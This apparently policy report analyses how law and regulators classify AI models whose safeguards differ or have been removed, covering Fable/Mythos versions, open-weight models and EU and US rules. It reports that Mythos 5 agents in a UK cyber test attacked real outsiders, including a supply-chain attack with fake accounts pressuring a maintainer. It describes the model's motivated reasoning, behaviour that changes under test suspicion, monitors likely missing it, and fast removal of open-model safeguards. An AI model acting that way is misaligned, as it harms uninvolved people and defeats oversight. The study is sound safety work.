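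A tested version can also be stronger than any version customers get. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. METR's results still give an upper bound on the released version's skill at AI research, so any reassurance they offered about that skill still holds. But a regulator who based a restriction on those results would be restricting a model that was never on sale. The regulator also couldn't assume that the two versions behave alike, because training that weakens one skill may change other behavior.

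### The UK test of July 2026

The clearest public evidence about Mythos 5's behavior comes from a test that went wrong. In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent must complete a task such as finding protected data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off and open internet access so that the agents could download tools.

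In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. It submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no harm from the runs, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

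AISI had opened the internet connection itself, so the agent had not escaped from a sealed environment. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within its intended scope. The prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, since AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

AISI points out that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Glasswing partners were already using Mythos 5 without Fable 5's cyber classifiers. No such classifier would therefore have stopped an agent from doing the same thing on a partner's network.

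Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests built by one evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They also ran without the released models' cyber safeguards, which Anthropic says is standard for such tests. A rule that covered only versions on general sale would not have applied to any of these incidents.

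### Replays and newer models

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the incident as partly a failure of alignment, which includes respecting the limits a model has been given.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode with simulated tools and no internet. An agent working on a long task periodically replaces its history with a written summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

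With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. But when the researchers asked it about the situation, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also examined why the model's answers so often described the maintainer as simulated. A common justification in those answers was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers have such files too. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing the task, but they had no access to the training details.

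Anthropic's own replays also showed that Mythos 5 was unusual. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of runs started from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

To see whether the July incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model is stuck on a security exercise and could get further by attacking an outsider. All the models ran with cyber classifiers off.

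| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
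| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something blocked it, so it might well score higher against an easier target. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its written reasoning correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated.

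The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, a single run in 300, may reflect a real improvement, or the newer model may have held back because it suspected a test. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and a model that holds back when it detects a test may not do so in real use. Mythos 5.1 also did worse in the replays of the July incident, where it frequently continued the attack even with clarifications that led it, when asked, to say that a real person would be harmed. Evidence about one Mythos release therefore can't simply be applied to the next, because the weights differ under the same name.

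### Whether the findings bear on Fable 5

AISI's investigators didn't include Fable 5 in either experiment, but the tendency they found almost certainly exists in it too, because the weights are identical and the classifiers don't alter them. Anthropic appears to accept tests without safeguards as evidence about its released models. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cyber testing.

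The 60% figure does not apply to Fable 5 with its safeguards on. The same kind of exercise would probably trigger the cyber classifiers, and in Anthropic's apps Opus 4.8 would then take over. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs. If the classifiers caught nine in ten such tasks at the outset, the combined rate would be 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 13%. The actual rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more room.

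The calculation also assumes that Opus 4.8 starts the task from the beginning, but the Chrome tests suggest that the switch can come many turns in. AISI's replays resemble a late switch because other models took over from Mythos 5 with the attack already prepared, and Opus 4.8 often continued the work. The replays differ in that the researchers had turned off Opus 4.8's cyber classifiers, whereas the copy behind Fable 5 has its own safeguards. Still, a safeguard that switches models partway through a task seems less reliable than one that stops the task.

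The classifiers may not help outside cybersecurity, because a model could also invent excuses to finish tasks that do not involve hacking. For example, if a Fable 5 user asked the model to win a dispute with a landlord, it could make up a complaint from a neighbour, which is not something a cyber filter looks for. It is unknown whether the model would do this. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that their evidence comes only from security exercises, while Anthropic, as quoted by The Indian Express, says the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents".

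Anthropic also says that its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately. But in an analysis of an earlier incident, cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that an offline monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The incidents differ, and the monitors may too, but it would be unwise to assume that monitoring catches such behaviour in either version.

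### The executive order's classified benchmark

The US government has a procedure that could give Fable and Mythos an official status, but its contents are secret. President Trump signed the executive order behind it on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched the first pair. The order gave agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August. The definition therefore depends on a score from a test that outsiders can't see, and the administration has not published the framework built around it.

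In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden advises its clients that a developer that takes part may have to plan for up to 30 days of government access. The developer can also work with the government to choose trusted partners who get the model early, but according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the order contains no criteria for choosing them. The scheme is voluntary, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing.

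Lutnick's letter of 26 June uses the phrase "Covered Models", which resembles the order's term. But he was probably not relying on the benchmark's threshold, because the benchmark wasn't due for another five weeks.

Nothing public shows whether the agencies measure a model with its safeguards on or off. The order's phrase "cyber capabilities of AI models" suggests they are off, since a filter doesn't change what the underlying model can do. CAISI's arrangements also suggest this, because they show that another part of the government already receives versions with reduced safeguards. Neither clue is conclusive, because the order concerns models that developers are about to release, and those usually come with filters.

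Whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same status depends on whether they are tested with safeguards on or off. With safeguards off, they have the same weights and must get the same score, so either both are covered or neither is. With safeguards on, the result depends on the test and the settings. Opus 4.8 answers blocked cyber requests in place of Fable 5. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 scored ten times as high, so almost any threshold would separate the two versions. On CyberGym, where the scores were 83.8% and 78.1%, a threshold of 80% would separate them and one of 75% would cover both. If the testers used the setting in which Fable 5 refuses flagged requests, it might score close to zero, and then no sensible threshold would cover it.

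If the agencies tested models with safeguards on, a model's status could also change whenever its filter did. They would need to repeat the test after each change, and a developer that adjusted its filter to stop blocking harmless requests might push its model over the threshold. If they tested with safeguards off, the status would last until the weights changed. OpenAI's cyber models would still need their own tests because retraining changed their weights.

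The drawback of testing with safeguards off is that good filters don't improve a developer's results. That seems tolerable under the order as written, because a covered model faces only early testing and a possible delay of a few weeks. Ignoring filters would be much harder to defend if Commerce used the same threshold to decide which models need an export licence, since Fable 5 would then need one however well its filters worked.

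## Open-weight models whose safeguards others have removed

A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses only the version it first releases. Anyone with a copy can then make a modified version, and the developer can't know which version a user has or withdraw it. When Anthropic lifts the cyber classifiers for a customer, by contrast, it knows which version that customer has and can withdraw it.

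*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Developers also cannot see how people use the models they download. People have fine-tuned thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards.

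Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that retraining a model on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken its refusals by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters may end up with a less restricted version without intending to or noticing.

### Thousands of altered copies

In May 2026, the Financial Times investigated the deliberate removal of safeguards in a report that the Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a free tool for removing safeguards, said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since 2025, and that these models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The Financial Times itself removed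 the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

The altered Llama answered questions about poisons that the original refused. In tests by the newspaper and the AI safety group Alice, an altered Gemma 3 answered a question about a gas attack on a crowded room and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

Weidmann's numbers are the least certain, because he was describing the success of his own software and because one person may download many models. The numbers average about 3,700 downloads per model. The ten-minute figure is better supported, because it comes from the newspaper's own attempt, and it matters more to a regulator. The tests show that the altered models stopped refusing, but not that their answers were correct or would have helped an attacker.

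Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models and said it evaluates its models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said Meta doesn't publish versions it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

If regulators defined a product by its weights, each of the more than 3,500 modified models made by users of Weidmann's tool would be a new product. Under a definition based on capability, the original Llama 3.3 and its copy without safeguards would be the same product, since anyone can remove the original's safeguards in about ten minutes.

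### Testing the altered version before release

Developers used to report how often an open model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues objected that such tests cover only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. So they tried to make the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that a capable attacker could, before OpenAI published the model in August 2025.

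The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology they also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

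On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than the human experts. A regulator who had tested only the released version would have concluded that it could not help a bioterrorist.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one, where it led by a point. It generally scored slightly higher than the other open models. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or hacking either. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

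The alteration made little difference in hacking. The released gpt-oss had never refused on the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to train away, and neither version completed a simulated network attack without hints. Judged by capability, the released and altered versions were different products in biology but the same product in hacking.

Readers can easily lose track of which version of a model a score describes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on tacit biological knowledge and troubleshooting, while Wallace and colleagues report that the altered model scored a point above the closed model on what seems to be the same test. The two figures may well describe different versions of gpt-oss.

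A real attacker might do better than OpenAI's researchers. Their training dataset was fairly small, their hacking agents had only basic tools, and they did not try teaching the model the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their altered gpt-oss with unaltered rival open models, so they probably overstated its lead.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues found that gpt-oss was the only frontier open model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. In November 2026, however, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open model GLM-5.2, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It requires worst-case testing before an open release and sets more cautious thresholds than for closed models, because a developer can't add safeguards afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research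 Priorities* (2026) also calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning, but warns that nobody yet knows how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

Government evaluators have used an easier method. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, in July, shortly before the planned release of its weights, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models they compared it with. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

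| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Exploit tasks, out of 41, in which the model could run any code it chose on the target | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

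UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes similar tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in which safeguards again had little effect. The institute made no special effort to bring out the models' full abilities and says its scores are probably slightly too low. Skipping that effort works for hacking tests as long as open models rarely refuse, but in biology it would have given gpt-oss a score of zero because of its refusals.

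### What export law can still reach

American export law mostly stops applying to a model once its weights are public, because published software and technology fall outside the regulations. An item is published, roughly, if anyone can get it and pass it on freely. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) therefore notes that whether an open model fell under the exclusion in ECCN 4E091, a control that was never enforced, depended on the model's licence terms.

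Publishing a model takes it outside the regulations, whether or not it has safeguards. This applies both to the developer's original release and to a copy that someone else posts publicly after removing the safeguards.

Suppose a security firm in Virginia downloads an open model, retrains it to attack industrial control systems and emails the file to a client in Jakarta. Because the retrained version is unpublished, it is probably subject to the regulations, although it would usually need no licence at present. If the firm posted the file on a public website instead, far more people would have it, but the regulations would probably not cover it at all.

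Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is just before publication, when the developer still holds every copy and Commerce could send it a letter like Lutnick's. Nobody has tested whether such a letter could lawfully stop a release.

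Regulators could also control hardware. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) argues that controls on computing power are the only kind that can realistically be enforced, because chips are scarce and traceable while copying software costs almost nothing. Such controls could limit the use of a model as well as its training, since running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, according to Tse and colleagues. But they would do nothing about a smaller model like Llama 3.3.

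MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would target the services where people get and run models, such as the sharing site Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. American law can reach those services, though he concedes that it can't easily reach facilities abroad without cooperation from other countries, especially China. Banning only the altered copies would achieve very little, because anyone who can still download the original can remove its safeguards again. The sites would have to take down the original too.

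Licensing the publication of weights would also raise a free-speech problem. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student, sued over export restrictions on an encryption algorithm he wanted to share, and the case helped establish that source code can be protected speech. An article in Lawfare argues that weights don't deserve the same protection, because people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while only machines read weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless.

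American courts have generally expected clear criteria, a prompt decision and quick access to a judge when the government licenses speech. Lutnick's June letters provided none of these. A developer who wanted to publish a model file would probably have a stronger free-speech claim than Anthropic, which wanted to sell a model's answers.

### Whether to ignore an open model's safeguards

The simplest rule would classify every open-weight model as if it had no safeguards. A regulator classifies a product to determine what recipients can do with it, and anyone who receives an open-weight model can remove its refusals in minutes without the developer noticing. One person can then share the modified model with everyone else. If the regulator has underestimated the danger, nobody can recall the model. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already applies this reasoning to encryption products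 with a switch that is easy to defeat.

One reply is that most people run the model as they find it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Download counts offer some support. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports over a billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models alone, compared with Weidmann's 13 million for everything made with his tool. (The two counts may not measure the same thing, and other people strip models by other means.)

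If most people use the safeguarded version of an open model, that limits harms that depend on how many people use an unfiltered one. For example, if a million teenagers ask the model about self-harm, nearly all of them will be using the version that answers carefully. This offers little protection where one user could do enormous damage, because that user would bother to remove the safeguards.

Some safeguards are hard to remove. The Singapore Consensus cites an experiment in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning than models protected by later safety training. A rule that ignored this safeguard would classify the model by knowledge it doesn't have and that an attacker might struggle to add.

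But filtering training data doesn't always work. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model did about as well in biology as one trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained without harmful data may therefore fail to recognise when someone is misusing it.

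So a regulator should probably ignore only the safeguards that an attacker could remove within a set budget, as BIS's treatment of towed arrays suggests. Wallace and colleagues in effect applied such a test with their seven-figure budget. The simplest rule, which ignores all safeguards, would give developers no credit for filtering that survived the test, and so less reason to filter.

MacCarthy argues that safeguards on open models are worth requiring even though people can remove them. He adds that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. The comparison is weak, because the developer of a closed model can watch for both and cut the user off, but MacCarthy's argument doesn't depend on it. A regulator could require refusal training for the sake of ordinary users and still disregard it when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

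The remaining objection is about the harm regulation could cause. Mishcon de Reya warns that a rich laboratory can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team can. It also describes work that depends on open models, such as analysing privileged documents that must stay on site, or authorised penetration tests that commercial models refuse to help with. If the classification led to export controls, developers would have to check who their customers are. An article in Just Security says this would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would mainly help Chinese ones spread.

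Most of these burdens come from how the regulator uses the classification. A rule could exempt any model too weak to be dangerous even without its safeguards, which would spare nearly all small developers.

A model that is dangerous without its safeguards, but no more dangerous than models already available, is a harder case. Blocking it would achieve little, and OpenAI relied partly on that reasoning when it released gpt-oss. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release appearing responsible. A regulator who compares new models with existing ones therefore also needs a fixed limit.

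### Controls on hosted American models and not on open Chinese ones

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5 but not for open models whose safeguards anyone could remove. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the same month, under a licence that lets people copy and alter it freely. Kimi K3 followed in July and, according to The National Law Review, beat Fable 5 to the top of a major coding leaderboard. In Tech Policy Press, Reddie notes the irony that open models have escaped the restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are released.

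The complaint is only partly fair. Officials were worried about hacking, and the Chinese models were not comparable in that area. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Commerce never restricted either. An official could say that she judged every model by what it can do without safeguards, and that only Mythos 5, and therefore Fable 5, was capable enough to warrant restriction.

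The complaint is stronger when it concerns the answers that got through Fable's filter, because according to Anthropic, Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 could produce them too. It may also grow stronger with time, because UK AISI estimates that the best open models are only four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking. The institute cautions that this estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

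Some officials wanted to restrict the Chinese models as well. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that sanctions were "on the table" and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed banning American businesses from using them, although a ban would have removed some of his competitors. He argued that legitimate American companies are unlikely to be attackers. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and admits that it would only work with China's participation.

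According to MacCarthy, the administration's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. CAISI's work on Kimi K3 shows that officials do test such models, but testing does not let them delay a release. If MacCarthy is right, the review covers only models that a developer could still withdraw.

Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that a Chinese proposal for new export controls has raised fears that China will cut off access to its open-weight models, though she doesn't think Beijing is stopping the releases now. If Beijing did stop them, copies already downloaded would still work, with or without their safeguards.

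## When a changed model counts as a new one in EU and US law

A law that requires developers to test a model or report on it before release also needs a rule for models that change afterwards. Developers would have to file a new report for each small correction if every change made a new model, but if no change did, they could report on a heavily filtered version and then remove the filter. The European Union, California and New York have laws that address this, and Congress is considering bills that would.

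To compare the definitions, suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it behind a filter that blocks requests for exploit code. It then switches off the filter for some customers. Separately, it retrains a copy to refuse less, using 0.1% of the original compute, or 2 × 10^23 operations. Later it publishes the weights, and an outsider downloads a copy and retrains it in the same way.

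### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes models from systems. According to its recitals, AI models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. Anthropic's chat app is a system in this sense, and the neural network that generates its answers is a model.

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, to document them and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the model in the example easily exceeds.

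A provider has to reduce the risks of its model, and filtering requests is an obvious way to do it, although a filter that runs on a separate computer looks like part of the system rather than the model. A provider that removes the filter still has this duty, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

For systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical care, the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" (the check before sale) that affects compliance with the safety requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a hospital's triage system sends doubtful cases to a doctor and the manufacturer switches that step off, the manufacturer could well have made a substantial modification without doing any training. The Act has no equivalent definition for general-purpose models, and the European Commission filled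 the gap with guidelines in July 2025.

### One pre-training run, one model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, when the model learns from its main body of data. Any changes the provider makes after that run, before or after release, are part of the same model's life cycle and do not create a new model.

In the example, then, the developer still has one model after switching off the filter and after retraining. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also count as one model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Cyber do too, despite their different weights, if OpenAI built both from a single pre-training run. The guidelines classify models by origin, as the January 2025 US export rule did when it grouped fine-tuned variants together. Names don't matter, so an official can't tell from the version numbers of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 whether Anthropic has one model or three.

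This lets developers improve a model every few weeks without starting again. It may also let them delay compliance in a way the Commission didn't intend. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. A developer could release a much altered version of such a model in 2026 and argue that it has the same deadline.

A different test applies to someone who modifies another company's model. The Commission reasons that they should become a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses compute as an indication of such a change, so the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

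For the model in the example, a third of the original training compute is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and the outsider's retraining used less than 1/300 of that. If he doesn't know how much compute the original took, he can use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. His retraining is still far below that.

The result is a little strange. The Commission treats about 10^23 operations as the point at which a model trained from scratch may count as general-purpose, so a small company that trains a weak chatbot with that much compute may have several of a provider's duties. The outsider has none, although he used twice as much compute to make a capable model more dangerous. Even an outsider who crosses the one-third threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

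The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion at first and expected the number to grow. The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could decide that a modification that used much less compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk.

### What the Code of Practice adds when safeguards change

A developer may have to reassess a changed model even if it legally counts as the same model. The details are in the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused.

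Signatories write a Model Report explaining why the systemic risks of their model are acceptable, and send it to the EU's AI Office. The report describes the versions of the model the company offers, including how their safeguards differ. If the company has reason to believe its justification no longer holds, it must update the report. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

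That covers both of the developer's acts in the example. If the report relied on the filter to show that the hacking risk was acceptable, the developer must reassess before giving any customer the unfiltered version. It must also reassess before offering the retrained copy if the report relied on the model's refusals. Both requirements apply regardless of how much compute the change took.

The new justification can include vetting, because the Code lists restricting access to vetted users as a possible safeguard, alongside filters and refusal training. Anthropic could therefore defend Mythos 5 by pointing to who receives it, but the Commission would still have to judge whether that was enough.

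The Code also lets a company skip some work, such as giving independent evaluators access to the model, when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The company must know that reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not raise materially different risks, must score at most negligibly higher on relevant capability tests, and must not differ in design or safeguards in a way likely to increase the risk.

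The result depends on which model is the reference. If Mythos 5 were the reference and the customers were the same, Fable 5 would pass, because it has the same weights and more filters. Mythos 5 would fail with Fable 5 as the reference, whatever its capability scores, because it lacks safeguards against a serious risk and that is a separate ground for failing. If the customers differ, Fable 5 might also fail when compared with Mythos 5, because millions of strangers can use it and the Code treats the way a company distributes a model as a source of risk.

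Where the shortcut doesn't apply, signatories must give outside evaluators both the model's most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only copy if one exists. Under the Code, then, one model can evidently have several versions.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The wording of such an order would matter to a company with two versions on one set of weights, because an order to withdraw "the model" would remove both.

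### California's derivatives

California's legislature took another approach in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month. The bill applied to "covered models", which required more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It defined a second category, the "covered model derivative", as an unmodified copy, a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, or a copy "combined with other software".

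Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with more compute than that, at a cost of over $10 million, would have made a new covered model and become its developer. Because the limit was fixed, it would have been a smaller share of the original training compute for larger models. It is 15% for the model in the example, compared with the Commission's third, and would be 1.5% for a model trained with ten times as much compute.

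Every version in the example would have been a derivative. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. Officials would not have needed to decide whether an unfiltered copy was the same product, because the developer's duty would have covered it either way.

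The burden would have fallen on developers who publish weights. A model that an outsider retrained to refuse less would also have counted as a derivative, so the original developer would have had to take reasonable care against a change it could not see or undo. Opponents feared that this would discourage open releases. Reasonable care is a milder standard than liability for everything an outsider does, but a developer could not have known in advance what a court would consider reasonable for a model whose safeguards can be removed in minutes.

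According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), state bills shifted away from liability and towards transparency after the veto of SB 1047, partly in response to the dispute over that bill.

### California's and New York's reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

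The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A company could write that it reports any version with fewer safeguards against cyberattacks, or only versions that score higher on capability tests. The developer in the example would have to report switching off the filter under the first policy but not the second, because the model's abilities haven't changed.

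Letting companies write the criterion for a new model helps because they know their own versions and the public can read what they chose. But the company with the narrowest criterion has the least to report, and the law gives officials little basis to object.

The outsider does not have to report to California under SB 53. The law applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and the outsider has used 0.1% as much compute as the original developer.

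New York's RAISE Act should lead to much the same results as California's law. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, also counted some models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models themselves, but later amendments brought the Act close to California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the two laws together when it compares their definitions with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. Under that draft, only companies with more than $50 million in revenue could count as frontier developers, which would exclude nearly every hobbyist who alters a downloaded model.

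The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of the emerging rules. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An audit checks a company's compliance, so it depends less on how many models the company has.

### The FRONTIER Act and changes in deployment

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The Act borrows California's threshold and duty to report, and adds a definition of the change that triggers a new report. It defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model weight and adding a new feature.

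This definition handles the switched-off filter well. The weights are unchanged, but the developer now deploys the model differently, and a model that will write exploits for customers may need a new risk assessment. Publishing the weights also counts as a modification, even though the file stays the same. That is sensible because publication permanently removes every safeguard outside the weights, though an engineer would find it an odd use of the word.

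Retraining fits less well, because a developer that retrains its model to refuse less has changed the model rather than its deployment. The developer could argue that it has made no substantial modification, since customers reach the new copy through the same service on the same terms. The drafters probably didn't intend this. Elsewhere, the bill counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification" as training towards the compute threshold, which suggests that the drafters also thought of modifications as changes to the weights. The bill would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write criteria, which could settle whether retraining counts.

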